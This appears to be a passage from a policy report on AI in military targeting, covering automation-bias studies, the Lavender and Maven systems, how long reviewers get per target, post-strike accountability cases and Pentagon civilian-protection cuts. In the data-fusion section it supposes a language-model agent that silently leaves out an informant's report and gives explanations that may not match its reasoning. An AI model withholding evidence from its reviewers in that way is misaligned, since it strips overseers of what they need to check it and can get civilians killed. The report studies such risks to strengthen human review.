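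*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a replica of a real military targeting system, also provides evidence of distrust. Its abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk and disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

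This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to software. It doesn't show that they catch its mistakes, because a reviewer who rejected a third of all proposals at random would also look averse to the software. The participants also weren't working through a long queue while a superior waited for results.

Two smaller studies suggest that the influence of advice depends on the kind of decision. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian officer cadets videos of a person approaching friendly troops with an object such as a rifle or a camera. The videos had correct labels, incorrect labels or no labels, and the labels imitated AI software. They made no detectable difference to whether the cadets fired, apparently because the cadets relied on what they could see for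 themselves.

By contrast, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, gave 62 American cadets a choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians, which no image could settle. The cadets had worked with a robot or human adviser for three months. After advice to minimise total deaths, 30 changed their answer, and the robot and the human had almost the same effect. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no comparison group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers anyway. Still, the result is worrying for proportionality judgements, which depend on values as well as facts.

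### What students and civilians can show about officers

Tests on civilians and students can show that a weakness exists and what makes it worse, but not how often a trained officer will approve a wrong target. The West Point comparison suggests that results from the public may overstate automation bias among soldiers, but cadets are not experienced officers either. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but it examined what shapes their trust in AI, not whether they notice its errors.

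Medicine offers better evidence about experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

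Like the Australian cadets, the radiologists had the evidence in front of them, but a mammogram is much harder to interpret than a video of someone holding a rifle. Many target images are probably closer in difficulty to the mammogram. Experience should therefore reduce officers' errors without eliminating them. A force would have to test its own reviewers on its own system to learn their error rate.

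### The Patriot shootdowns

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Tornado was returning to base, and its identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot system misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

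According to the British inquiry, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they had poor contact with units that might have recognised the aircraft. They were free to hold fire, but would have risked their own lives if the aircraft had really been a missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of relying on the automated settings.

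The crew were following their training, so "automation bias" only partly describes what they did. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about AI, arguing that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior levels of the organisation. A more sceptical crew would have helped only if they had also had some way to identify the plane.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

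Israel's Lavender system helped list 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets in the first weeks of the war, according to GRIP's *Algorithmic targeting* (2025). In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They also said an internal check had found the system wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

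The Israeli military denied this account. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, restates the military's principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force.

That principle doesn't answer the allegation, because a commander can make a final decision in 20 seconds. The claim about independent examination does contradict what the officers said, but outsiders can't tell which account is right without records of how long reviewers spent and what they looked at. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute Lavender's use to the levels of confidence Israeli commanders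 were willing to accept.

If they are right, longer reviews might not have prevented many mistakes. If commanders accept anyone with a 90 percent chance of being a fighter, reviewers who apply that standard carefully will still approve many civilians. At an error rate of 10 percent, a list of 37,000 names would contain 3,700 wrong ones, although being listed did not necessarily lead to an attack.

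The officers' accounts also appear to conflict with *Black Box Warfare*, which found soldiers reluctant to follow software. Both could be accurate, since people may distrust a machine when they consider one strike in a study but approve its suggestions quickly when hundreds are waiting.

### A thousand attacks in a day

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 moved even faster. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Kahn and colleagues report that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System to give senior commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that such targeting may move too fast for humans to check (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway,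 Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) has since suggested what lawmakers could ask defence officials about these systems.

It would be useful to know how many people reviewed the targets, but the number is not public. In a hypothetical case where 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours, they would have 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. More targets would leave less time for each, and requiring two people to check every target would halve the time each person could spend on it.

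| Targets per day | Time per target, one reviewer each | Time per target, two reviewers each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 500 | 28.8 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 37,000 | 23 seconds | 12 seconds |

The real reviewers may have had much more time, because staff can prepare and check targets weeks before a war begins, or less, because nobody works for 12 hours without a break. Tiredness also matters. In an experiment on detecting undersea threats, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that fatigue made participants more confident in their false alarms.

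Fourteen minutes may be enough to compare a building's file with a recent image, if the image is ready, but it is unlikely to be enough to establish that the man carrying a certain phone is a militia commander. An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time between targets. They could sensibly spend two minutes on an isolated radar and an hour on a house.

Part of Maven's appeal is that it needs fewer people. Kahn and colleagues write that an American corps with 20 staff used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. If the number of targets stayed the same, each would get about a hundredth as much human attention. That may be harmless if the software has replaced copying and searching, but not if some of the people it replaced used to check whether the file was right.

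### Judgement before the reviewer arrives

*Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* observes that legal discussion of how to verify targets with these systems has concentrated on the operator's time, knowledge and biases. But even a well-rested expert with plenty of time can judge only what reaches the screen. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that some new systems make the important judgements before anything is displayed.

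Davidovic is concerned about AI agents built on large language models and used for data fusion, which combines reports from drones, radars, phones and patrols into one picture. Older fusion software follows goals its makers set in advance. A commander could instead tell an agent in ordinary language to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent would divide the job into smaller tasks, point sensors at the trucks, decide which conflicting reports to rely on, and stop when it had enough evidence.

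These abilities make the agent useful, but they involve initiative and interpretation that people used to provide. By the time a person sees the result, the agent has already determined what to look for and what to ignore. Davidovic concludes that human judgement becomes ineffectual in that part of the process, and that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents for data fusion or battle management in lethal operations for the foreseeable future.

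Suppose an AI agent is tracking a militia commander. A drone films a white pickup, and the commander's phone is moving along the same road. An informant has reported that the commander gave the phone to a cousin last week, but the agent rates the informant as unreliable, leaves the report out, and tells the reviewer that the commander is in the pickup. The reviewer could study the footage for fourteen minutes without learning that the cousin may have the phone.

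Human analysts also leave things out, and commanders have always relied on other people's interpretations, but a commander can ask an analyst what the summary omitted. An agent can answer questions too, though its explanation may not match what produced the result. Every copy of an agent may also share the same fault, as with autonomous weapons.

It is unclear how far armed forces have gone in this direction. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's platform for combining sensor data, has a language-model agent at its core. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, however, calls for agents in decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

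The argument is convincing against relying on final approval alone. It doesn't rule out human review of an agent's work, because a force could assign people to check the fusion itself or require the agent to show the evidence it rejected. Davidovic considers a complete ban unrealistic, so these measures matter even to someone who fully accepts the argument.

### Designing a review that works

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, list four features that would protect human authority. Staff should be able to reject an output without disrupting their work, and to trace the model version, data and rules behind it. Ambiguous or high-consequence cases should go automatically to a more senior level, and no output should trigger an attack by itself. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it.

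Tracing would have helped in the pickup example only if the trace had included the informant's report and been short, since nobody can read 400 source documents in 14 minutes. A good display would put the strongest evidence against striking the target beside the evidence for striking it.

Explanations need testing too, and the best test is whether they raise approval of correct proposals more than approval of wrong ones. In the Israeli experiments, explanations made people more willing to rely on the software, which is an improvement only if the software is right. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

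Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice. This may not be enough, because their participants recorded an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. A stronger version would use two reviewers, hide the software's conclusion from one of them, and send any disagreement to a senior officer.

Automatic escalation gives reviewers more time for difficult cases. If the 20 hypothetical reviewers spent five minutes on each of 900 simple targets, they would have 99 minutes for each of the remaining 100. The hard part is choosing the 100. If the choice depends on the software's confidence, a target it misidentifies with high confidence will get only five minutes. Better triggers would include an old file, a nearby school, or reliance on a single source. The alert must also be hard to dismiss, as Minab showed.

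A force could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by secretly adding files that it knows to be wrong. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 36 and 81 percent. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53 and 67 percent. If 20 of 1,000 real target files were wrong, reviewers with a 60 percent catch rate would miss eight.

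Planting errors in the files that reviewers check would show whether human review works, which no approval rule can do. The planted errors must be as subtle as real ones, or the test will overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. The force must also make certain that a planted file can never reach a crew, because the crew could kill someone by striking a fake target with real coordinates.

Limiting the number of targets protects the time reviewers have for each one. If each target needs at least 30 minutes, 20 reviewers working 12 hours can handle at most 480 a day, and the rest must wait. A force under missile attack would need an exception. Commanders might also evade the limit by counting untrained staff as reviewers, so it would work best combined with planted errors that test whether reviewers catch mistakes.

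Shereshevsky gives a different reason to limit the number of targets. Armies have left many lawful targets alone, partly because they couldn't attack them all. In Shereshevsky's example, human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Even perfect reviewers would approve all of them, because they are lawful, and the destruction could be enormous. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky notes that armies might seek widespread destruction without AI.

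Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany suggest presuming that a software-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this could encourage defenders to hide among civilians. It would also give attackers a reason to deny that software assisted a strike.

All these measures depend on reviewers being free to reject targets. If the officer who must deliver 1,000 targets also writes the reviewers' performance reports, the reviewers will learn to approve. A separate office should assess them and treat a well-founded rejection as good work. Otherwise the reviewer becomes the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a queue that somebody else made too long.

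### Software as a second check on people

Software can improve human review as well as undermine it. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people were more accurate with the program's help than without it at every speed tested. A program can compare the date of every file with the latest image, search the no-strike list under several spellings of a name, and do both as thoroughly in the twelfth hour as in the first.

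In the same experiment, the program did better alone than people did with its help. If targeting software ever became that accurate, reviewers who could overrule it in either direction might make the results worse. This is less of a concern with reviewers who can only stop a strike, because wrongly stopping a planned attack usually just delays it, while wrongly approving one can kill a family.

This suggests requiring both the person and a checking program to agree before a planned strike goes ahead. If each misses 20 percent of wrong targets and their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent of wrong targets would pass both. If each also blocks 10 percent of right targets, 19 percent of those would be held up. That delay seems acceptable when the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, but not when a crew has a minute to stop an incoming missile. The gain also depends on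 the program using different data from the software that proposed the target.

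## Accountability after a strike

Even two good checks will miss some wrong targets, and the force must then answer for the harm. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. After a strike, that person usually belongs to the same chain of command as the people who planned and approved it.

### From a report of harm to an investigation

Suppose a farmer tells an aid group that an air strike killed his brother. If the aircraft was American, the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) sets out what should happen next. This instruction is still official policy, although the Pentagon has since cut most of the staff who were meant to apply it.

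Regional commanders must ensure, as far as practicable, that their forces archive strike data in time for a later inquiry. The unit that carried out the strike often holds the best evidence, such as video and radio recordings, and has the most to fear from it. Evidence can also be lost by accident, because storage systems may record over old video unless someone asks to keep it. After Dutch aircraft bombed the Iraqi town of Hawija in 2015, the Dutch defence ministry told an independent commission that it no longer had footage of the attack. The ministry found some in 2025, after the commission had reported.

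Next, a team at the regional headquarters called a civilian harm assessment cell compares the farmer's report with the force's list of its own strikes. If no American operation fits, the team may recommend closing the case. A narrow search can miss the right strike, for instance if the farmer names the nearest town and the list gives coordinates eight kilometres away. The instruction therefore tells staff to search a suitably wide area and period, and to ask the source for missing details.

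If the case passes this initial review, staff assess whether the operation "more likely than not" harmed civilians. This standard is fairly low. A case meets it if there is reason to believe that civilians died and no better reason to believe that they did not, and staff can conclude this without examining any images. The assessment should estimate the number of casualties and explain the cause, and staff must reopen it if new information could change the result. It does not determine whether anyone broke the law.

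Those who carry out the review and the assessment must be objective and must not have been directly involved in the strike. But the regional commander or a delegate approves both, and the instruction does not expressly stop commanders from approving findings about strikes they ordered. Commanders can also reject an assessment and give the job to another unit. Outsiders could rarely tell whether they did so because the assessment was flawed or because they wanted a different answer.

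A commander may order a formal investigation if the assessment leaves questions open or suggests misconduct. The investigating officer works for that commander and may have to criticise the commander's own orders. If credible information points to a crime, staff must suspend the assessment, preserve the evidence and notify the military's criminal investigators. Those investigators are more independent, but they may never hear of a case unless the force's own staff recognise the signs of a crime.

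An outside inquiry would avoid much of this conflict. After an American gunship attacked its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the medical charity Doctors Without Borders asked the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under Additional Protocol I, to investigate. According to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), the commission can do so only if all the parties agree, and the United States had not agreed.

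### Punishment, payment and publication

American commanders can punish subordinates without a trial, for example by reprimanding them in writing or removing them from a post. A written reprimand can end an officer's career. Commanders also normally decide whether to send someone to a court-martial for dereliction of duty. For murder and manslaughter, a reform that took effect at the end of 2023 gave that decision to military prosecutors outside the chain of command. The reform removed a conflict of interest, because the defence may blame the commander's own orders.

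Commanders also decide whether to pay victims. American law gives people harmed in combat no general right to compensation, and the instruction states that it creates no right enforceable in court. The payments are expressions of condolence, and commanders can instead offer medical care, repairs or a memorial. Commanders can act before an assessment is complete, which matters to a family that has lost its only earner. But a payment draws attention to a mistake that a commander might prefer not to acknowledge.

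Under the instruction, each regional command should publish the reports it receives and the results of its inquiries at least quarterly. It may withhold details for reasons such as security, privacy or a pending criminal case, and it decides itself whether those reasons apply. Officials should also speak of "information" about civilian harm instead of "evidence", and of "results" instead of "findings". This wording keeps an assessment distinct from a criminal case, but it can also make a well-documented death sound unconfirmed.

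Finally, commanders should change the procedures that failed. They send lessons to a central Pentagon office but leave out findings about individual fault, an omission that probably makes units more willing to share their mistakes. The commander still chooses which recommendations to accept, and ordering more training for analysts is easier than admitting that headquarters demanded too many targets.

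### Four strikes compared

At Kunduz, the gunship fired for 30 minutes before anyone realised the mistake, according to PBS. Its crew had meant to attack an Afghan intelligence building about 450 yards away. Doctors Without Borders counts 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

The target in Hawija was an Islamic State car-bomb factory. The explosives inside blew up and wrecked the surrounding district, killing at least 70 people by most accounts. The standard method of estimating collateral damage did not allow for such secondary explosions. The 2023 American instruction calls for expert analysis of what could happen when a target contains weapons-related materials.

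In August 2021, American forces mistakenly killed an aid worker and nine other civilians in a drone strike in Kabul. In Gaza on 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three vehicles of the food charity World Central Kitchen one after another and killed seven aid workers, although the charity had coordinated its movements with the Israeli military.

| Strike | Official findings | Punishment | Payment | Publication |
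|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | Errors, and breaches of the law of armed conflict, but no war crime | 16 people disciplined, none tried | $6,000 per death and $3,000 per injury; $5.7 million to rebuild | Redacted report after almost seven months |
| Hawija, 2015 | No grounds for prosecution; a later commission faulted the ministry's reliance on American information and its statements to parliament | None | About €4.4 million for community projects, not individuals | Dutch role public after four years; commission's report after nearly ten |
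| Kabul, 2021 | Errors and confirmation bias, but no breach of the law | None | Condolence payments offered | Mistake admitted after 19 days; inspector general's report classified |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Mistaken identification and breaches of procedure | Two officers dismissed from their posts, three senior commanders reprimanded | None announced with the findings | Summary after four days |

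The severity of the punishments did not match the number of deaths. Investigators in the Kunduz and Gaza cases found that people had broken rules or procedures, and superiors punished some of those people. After the other two strikes, nobody was disciplined. A force with looser procedures may therefore punish fewer people for the same harm, and senior officers, who write the procedures, have little reason to tighten them.

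Mic's *US Airstrike on Afghan Doctors Without Borders Hospital Ruled Mistake* reports that, after the Kunduz strike, seven people received letters of reprimand, six were sent for counselling, two were sent for retraining, and one was suspended and removed from his post. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that boards were to examine whether three members of the aircrew should keep their flight certification. None of the 16 faced a court-martial, according to RFE/RL.

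The payments were small. U.S. Central Command announced that more than 170 people and families had received condolence money. Even if 170 recipients had each received the higher sum, the total would have been about $1 million, less than a fifth of the amount set aside for the building.

The changes in procedure were more substantial. Crews now carry the no-strike list in their aircraft's systems, according to Bangor Daily News (2016), and the charity received direct contact details for the American command centre. Both address failures that night, when the crew had no list identifying the hospital and the charity's calls for help did not stop the attack in time.

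The conflict of interest is clearest in the Kabul strike. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Officers were looking for a white Toyota Corolla, and mistook a laptop being put into one for a bomb (Jefferson Public Radio, 2021). Two senior commanders then sent the defence secretary their recommendations and proposed no punishments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*. One of them, General Kenneth McKenzie, headed the command responsible for the strike. He had publicly admitted the mistake at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021), but any inquiry into who was at fault could have extended to his own decisions.

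The Pentagon also told the aid worker's employer that the victims "bore no blame", and offered condolence payments and help moving to the United States, according to WRVO Public Media (2021).

All four cases are unusual because journalists, charities or foreign governments kept asking questions. The first official accounts of the Kabul and Hawija strikes were wrong, and reporters did much to correct them. A strike on a remote farm is less likely to get that attention, so these cases probably make military accountability look better than it usually is.

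### Why investigators find error without crime

None of the four strikes appears to have led to a criminal trial. The American military explained its reasoning most fully after Kunduz. In a summary quoted by Courthouse News, it accepted that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but said the label "war crimes" is "typically reserved for intentional acts". John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the supposed requirement of intent "flatly wrong".

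Both positions have some merit. Sifton's objection is strongest if someone at Kunduz was reckless, because some courts have accepted recklessness as enough for a war crime. But investigators concluded only that commanders should have known the compound was a hospital, which suggests negligence rather than recklessness.

A finding by investigators that no war crime occurred does not settle whether anyone should stand trial. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, and a person can commit manslaughter through serious enough negligence.

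Armed forces have several reasons for treating mistakes leniently. Soldiers decide quickly and with poor information, and it is unfair to judge them by facts that emerged later. A crew that fears prison may hesitate to help troops under fire. The best reason is probably that people who expect prosecution have a strong motive to stay silent, so investigators learn less about how to prevent the next mistake.

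Critics can accept all of this and still object to the results. A rule against judging decisions in hindsight does not protect people who ignored information they had at the time. Armed forces can also encourage honesty without giving up punishment. After a serious aircraft crash, the American military typically runs a confidential safety investigation to learn the cause and a separate one that can support legal action. It could run the same two kinds of investigation after a strike on a hospital.

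The structure of the inquiries also makes a finding of error more likely. The first investigators usually have to explain what happened, and they often find several small failures by different people, none of which looks criminal alone. If commanders then respond to each failure with counselling, no court decides how careless an officer must be before a mistake becomes an offence.

### The American programme and the cuts

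The Department of Defense released its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* in August 2022, with 133 actions to be completed by September 2025. Just Security traces the plan to press reports of botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria and to pressure from campaign groups. It called for specialists to study how civilians live in a combat zone, assessment cells to investigate harm, and "red teams" to challenge the identification of targets. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train staff and collect lessons. The 2023 instruction made much of this standing policy.

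The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025, though an appendix to the report lists only six. The department had fully completed none by the deadline. Some of the delay came before any cuts. The committee in charge did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, and 14 parts of the department reported trouble hiring and training qualified people. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, disputes the criticism of the committee.

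Soon after taking office, Hegseth asked commanders whether to cut 65 percent of the civilian-protection programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine commanders chose the 65 percent cut and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The Army's civilian leadership supported abolishing the programme. By April 2026 Hegseth had announced no formal decision, but the programme had lost most of its money and staff.

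| Part of the programme | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff across the department | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Center of Excellence | About 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 16, or 10 by another account | 1 |
| Senior committee | Seven meetings in two years | No meetings between December 2024 and September 2025 |
| Database of civilian harm | Due in October 2025 | Cancelled |

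The Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) gives figures showing that the centre lost more than three-quarters of its staff, though it describes the loss as about two-thirds.

The centre continued some of its work. It trained 212 people in the year to September 2025, ran a course for staff who assess civilian harm, and studied the 2025 air campaign in Yemen. It also helped add information about civilians to the maps in the Maven Smart System, and built an AI assistant that cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 percent in one exercise. That figure does not measure the accuracy of the results. Wes Bryant, formerly the centre's chief of harm assessments, told The Intercept that the remaining staff have little or no influence on operations (*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026).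 Bryant lost that job in the cuts and may be bitter about them, but a serving official who read his broader criticism agreed with it.

Congress has not repealed the laws behind the programme, which require the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run the centre. The under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, told the inspector general that the department complies because it has named a responsible official and the centre still has full-time staff. The inspector general disagreed because the law also assigns specific tasks to the official and the centre. The inspector general's reading is stronger, because under Colby's the department could comply even if none of those tasks were done.

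In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size, and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a decision. In September, Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States would send no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded.

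It is harder to establish whether the cuts led to more civilian deaths. According to Singh and Ali (2026), the Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed and 243 wounded by its operations in 2025, compared with two killed and two wounded in 2024. All the casualties in the 2025 count came from three strikes in Yemen that April, and 15 other incidents there were still under assessment in February 2026. Airwars recorded reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in the same campaign. The Pentagon's total also omits the boat strikes (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). An official quoted by Turse called the Pentagon's report a "joke".

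The rise does not prove that the cuts were responsible, because the Yemen campaign was also a large escalation. Good measures of the programme's effect might have helped to show whether they were, but the Pentagon had rejected a recommendation from Congress's auditors to create them. The best evidence that the programme worked is therefore the testimony of commanders, who had an interest in keeping their staff but little to gain from contradicting a new defence secretary.

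The effect on investigations is clearer. In May 2026, Admiral Cooper of Central Command knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after American forces had used 13,629 munitions against Iran. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. Staff may have assessed more than one report, since assessments are a separate step from investigations. But if a proper assessment took one person a week, 300 reports would take one person almost six years and 16 people about 19 weeks.

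The Intercept also found that Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had no way to receive Airwars' reports of civilian casualties after the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the reports to the nine people at the centre.

### Which casualty figures officials may cite

*Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026), a Department of War memorandum of 9 June, bars officials from citing as authoritative any figures on deaths in war that come from an organisation the United States has designated as terrorist, a government body that such an organisation controls, or any source that relies on their figures. The rule covers testimony as well as press statements. It implements a law that Congress passed in December 2024, and it expires on 9 June 2027.

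Officials may still mention such figures to rebut them or to distance the department from them. If they have no credible figure from an appropriate source, they must not estimate one and should say that the department cannot provide an assessment. They must also check whether figures from other American agencies or foreign governments come from a prohibited source.

The memorandum's stated purpose is reasonable, since armed groups do manipulate casualty figures and a Pentagon spokesperson can make those figures more credible by repeating them. Its weakness is that it excludes sources because of who controls them, even if their figures have been accurate. In Gaza, where Hamas runs the health ministry, United Nations counts after earlier wars came fairly close to the ministry's totals. Yet an official could not cite the ministry, or a UN report that relied on its figures, as authoritative.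 The rule's scope is less clear for Iran, because the United States has designated the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, but that does not show that they control every hospital or ministry that counts the dead.

The memorandum applies only to public communications. Assessment staff can still use a hospital's list of names to investigate a strike, and the 2023 instruction tells them to consider outside sources. The danger comes from combining the memorandum with the cuts. If the department has few people to count the dead and cannot publicly cite many of the outside sources that do, it will more often answer that it has no assessment.

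### Britain's records of civilian harm

In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the British Ministry of Defence for its "failure to record civilian harm" while it plans to use more AI in targeting. Overton runs Action on Armed Violence, a London charity that monitors the effects of explosive weapons.

The ministry has long answered such criticism by saying that it minimises the risk through careful targeting and examines the data from every mission afterwards. For its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, it acknowledged one civilian death, in Syria in March 2018, and maintained that it had seen no evidence of others.

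Mission data does not usually reveal civilian deaths, so a lack of evidence in it is a weak reason for the ministry to reject a report of them. Video from above may show a collapsed roof, but it seldom shows whether a family was under it. The American standard deals with this problem better, because staff consider reports from outside and ask what probably happened. The ministry could answer much of the criticism, without having to accept every claim, by keeping a public register of all the reports it receives and its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

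### What records from AI systems could add

Targeting software can keep a detailed log of what it displayed and what its users did. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a lorry that turns out to be carrying refugees. The log shows that the software proposed the lorry as a rocket launcher at 14:03:10, based on a nine-day-old image. A warning about the image appeared two seconds later. The officer dismissed the warning three seconds after that and approved the target at 14:03:31 without opening the image.

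If the officer has told investigators that he studied the image carefully before approving, the log gives them good reason to doubt him. They can also use it to examine the role of his superiors. If every officer on the shift dismissed nearly all such warnings, the workload or a badly designed alert is a more likely cause than one officer's carelessness. Engineers who have the same version of the software and the same data can rerun the case to test whether a newer image would have changed the proposal.

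None of this shows what the officer was thinking. He might have examined the lorry for an hour on another screen, or heard from a colleague that a drone crew had just confirmed it. He might have closed the warning without reading it. If he had spent ten minutes on the page, he could have been thinking hard or talking to someone about something else. Requiring him to type his reasons would help only a little, because busy people soon learn to paste in the same sentence.

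In a criminal case, a log showing that an officer dismissed a warning supports the claim that he knew of a risk, but a court would still have to infer that he understood it and chose to go ahead. Investigators should therefore interview the officer before showing him the log, so that he cannot fit his account to it.

The log also needs protection from the people it might embarrass. If the unit that fired controls the only copy, it has the same conflict of interest as with video. The system could send a copy to an office outside the unit's chain of command as each entry is made, before anyone knows which strikes will turn out to be mistakes.

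## Checks from outside the chain of command

An office that holds a second copy of a strike log is outside the unit that fired, but it works for the same defence secretary. The military's lawyers and weapons testers also work for the secretary, who can replace them, as Hegseth did with the services' top lawyers. The Pentagon's inspector general is legally more independent but cannot order commanders to change anything.

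The case for letting the armed forces check themselves is reasonable. Officers know their weapons better than outsiders do, can read the secret files, and have an incentive to reject drones that would attack their own side. That incentive does less to protect foreign civilians, who cannot vote against the people who bombed them. Internal safeguards are also easy to remove. The civilian-protection programme lost most of its staff even though Congress had not repealed the laws behind it.

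### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

Under the first two, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to AI, give their staff the most advanced models "without delay", and adapt commercial or open-source products where they can. Under assurance, AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and operate within the law. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. This implies that people will supervise military AI, but not that they will approve each attack. The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, but the Pentagon does not appear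 to have published one.

The assurance pillar also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that all four pillars will become requirements in government contracts.

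The accountability pillar is narrower than its name suggests. It forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and requires them to respect civil liberties and Americans' privacy. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met". "These obligations" are the ones just listed, so the sentence covers a commander whose unit uses AI to spy unlawfully on Americans but not one whose unit uses it to bomb the wrong house. The memorandum mentions civilian harm only in its introduction, which presents AI as a way to make operations precise and minimise such harm.

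Commentators have nevertheless treated the memorandum as a general rule on military AI. Nguyen and Horowitz assess it in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, credits it with making commanders responsible for the appropriate use of AI, and considers human responsibility the right basis for governing the technology in war. Nguyen also says it makes agency leaders and commanders accountable.

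This reading has some basis. The introduction praises an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" from the democratic process down to the people who carry out a mission, and the assurance pillar requires AI systems to comply with the law, including the law of armed conflict. But the praise creates no duty, and the assurance pillar describes what kind of system to field without naming anyone who must answer when it kills a civilian. Commanders do answer for unlawful strikes, but under other rules, as they did before June 2026. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", which is a broader principle than the one in the accountability pillar.

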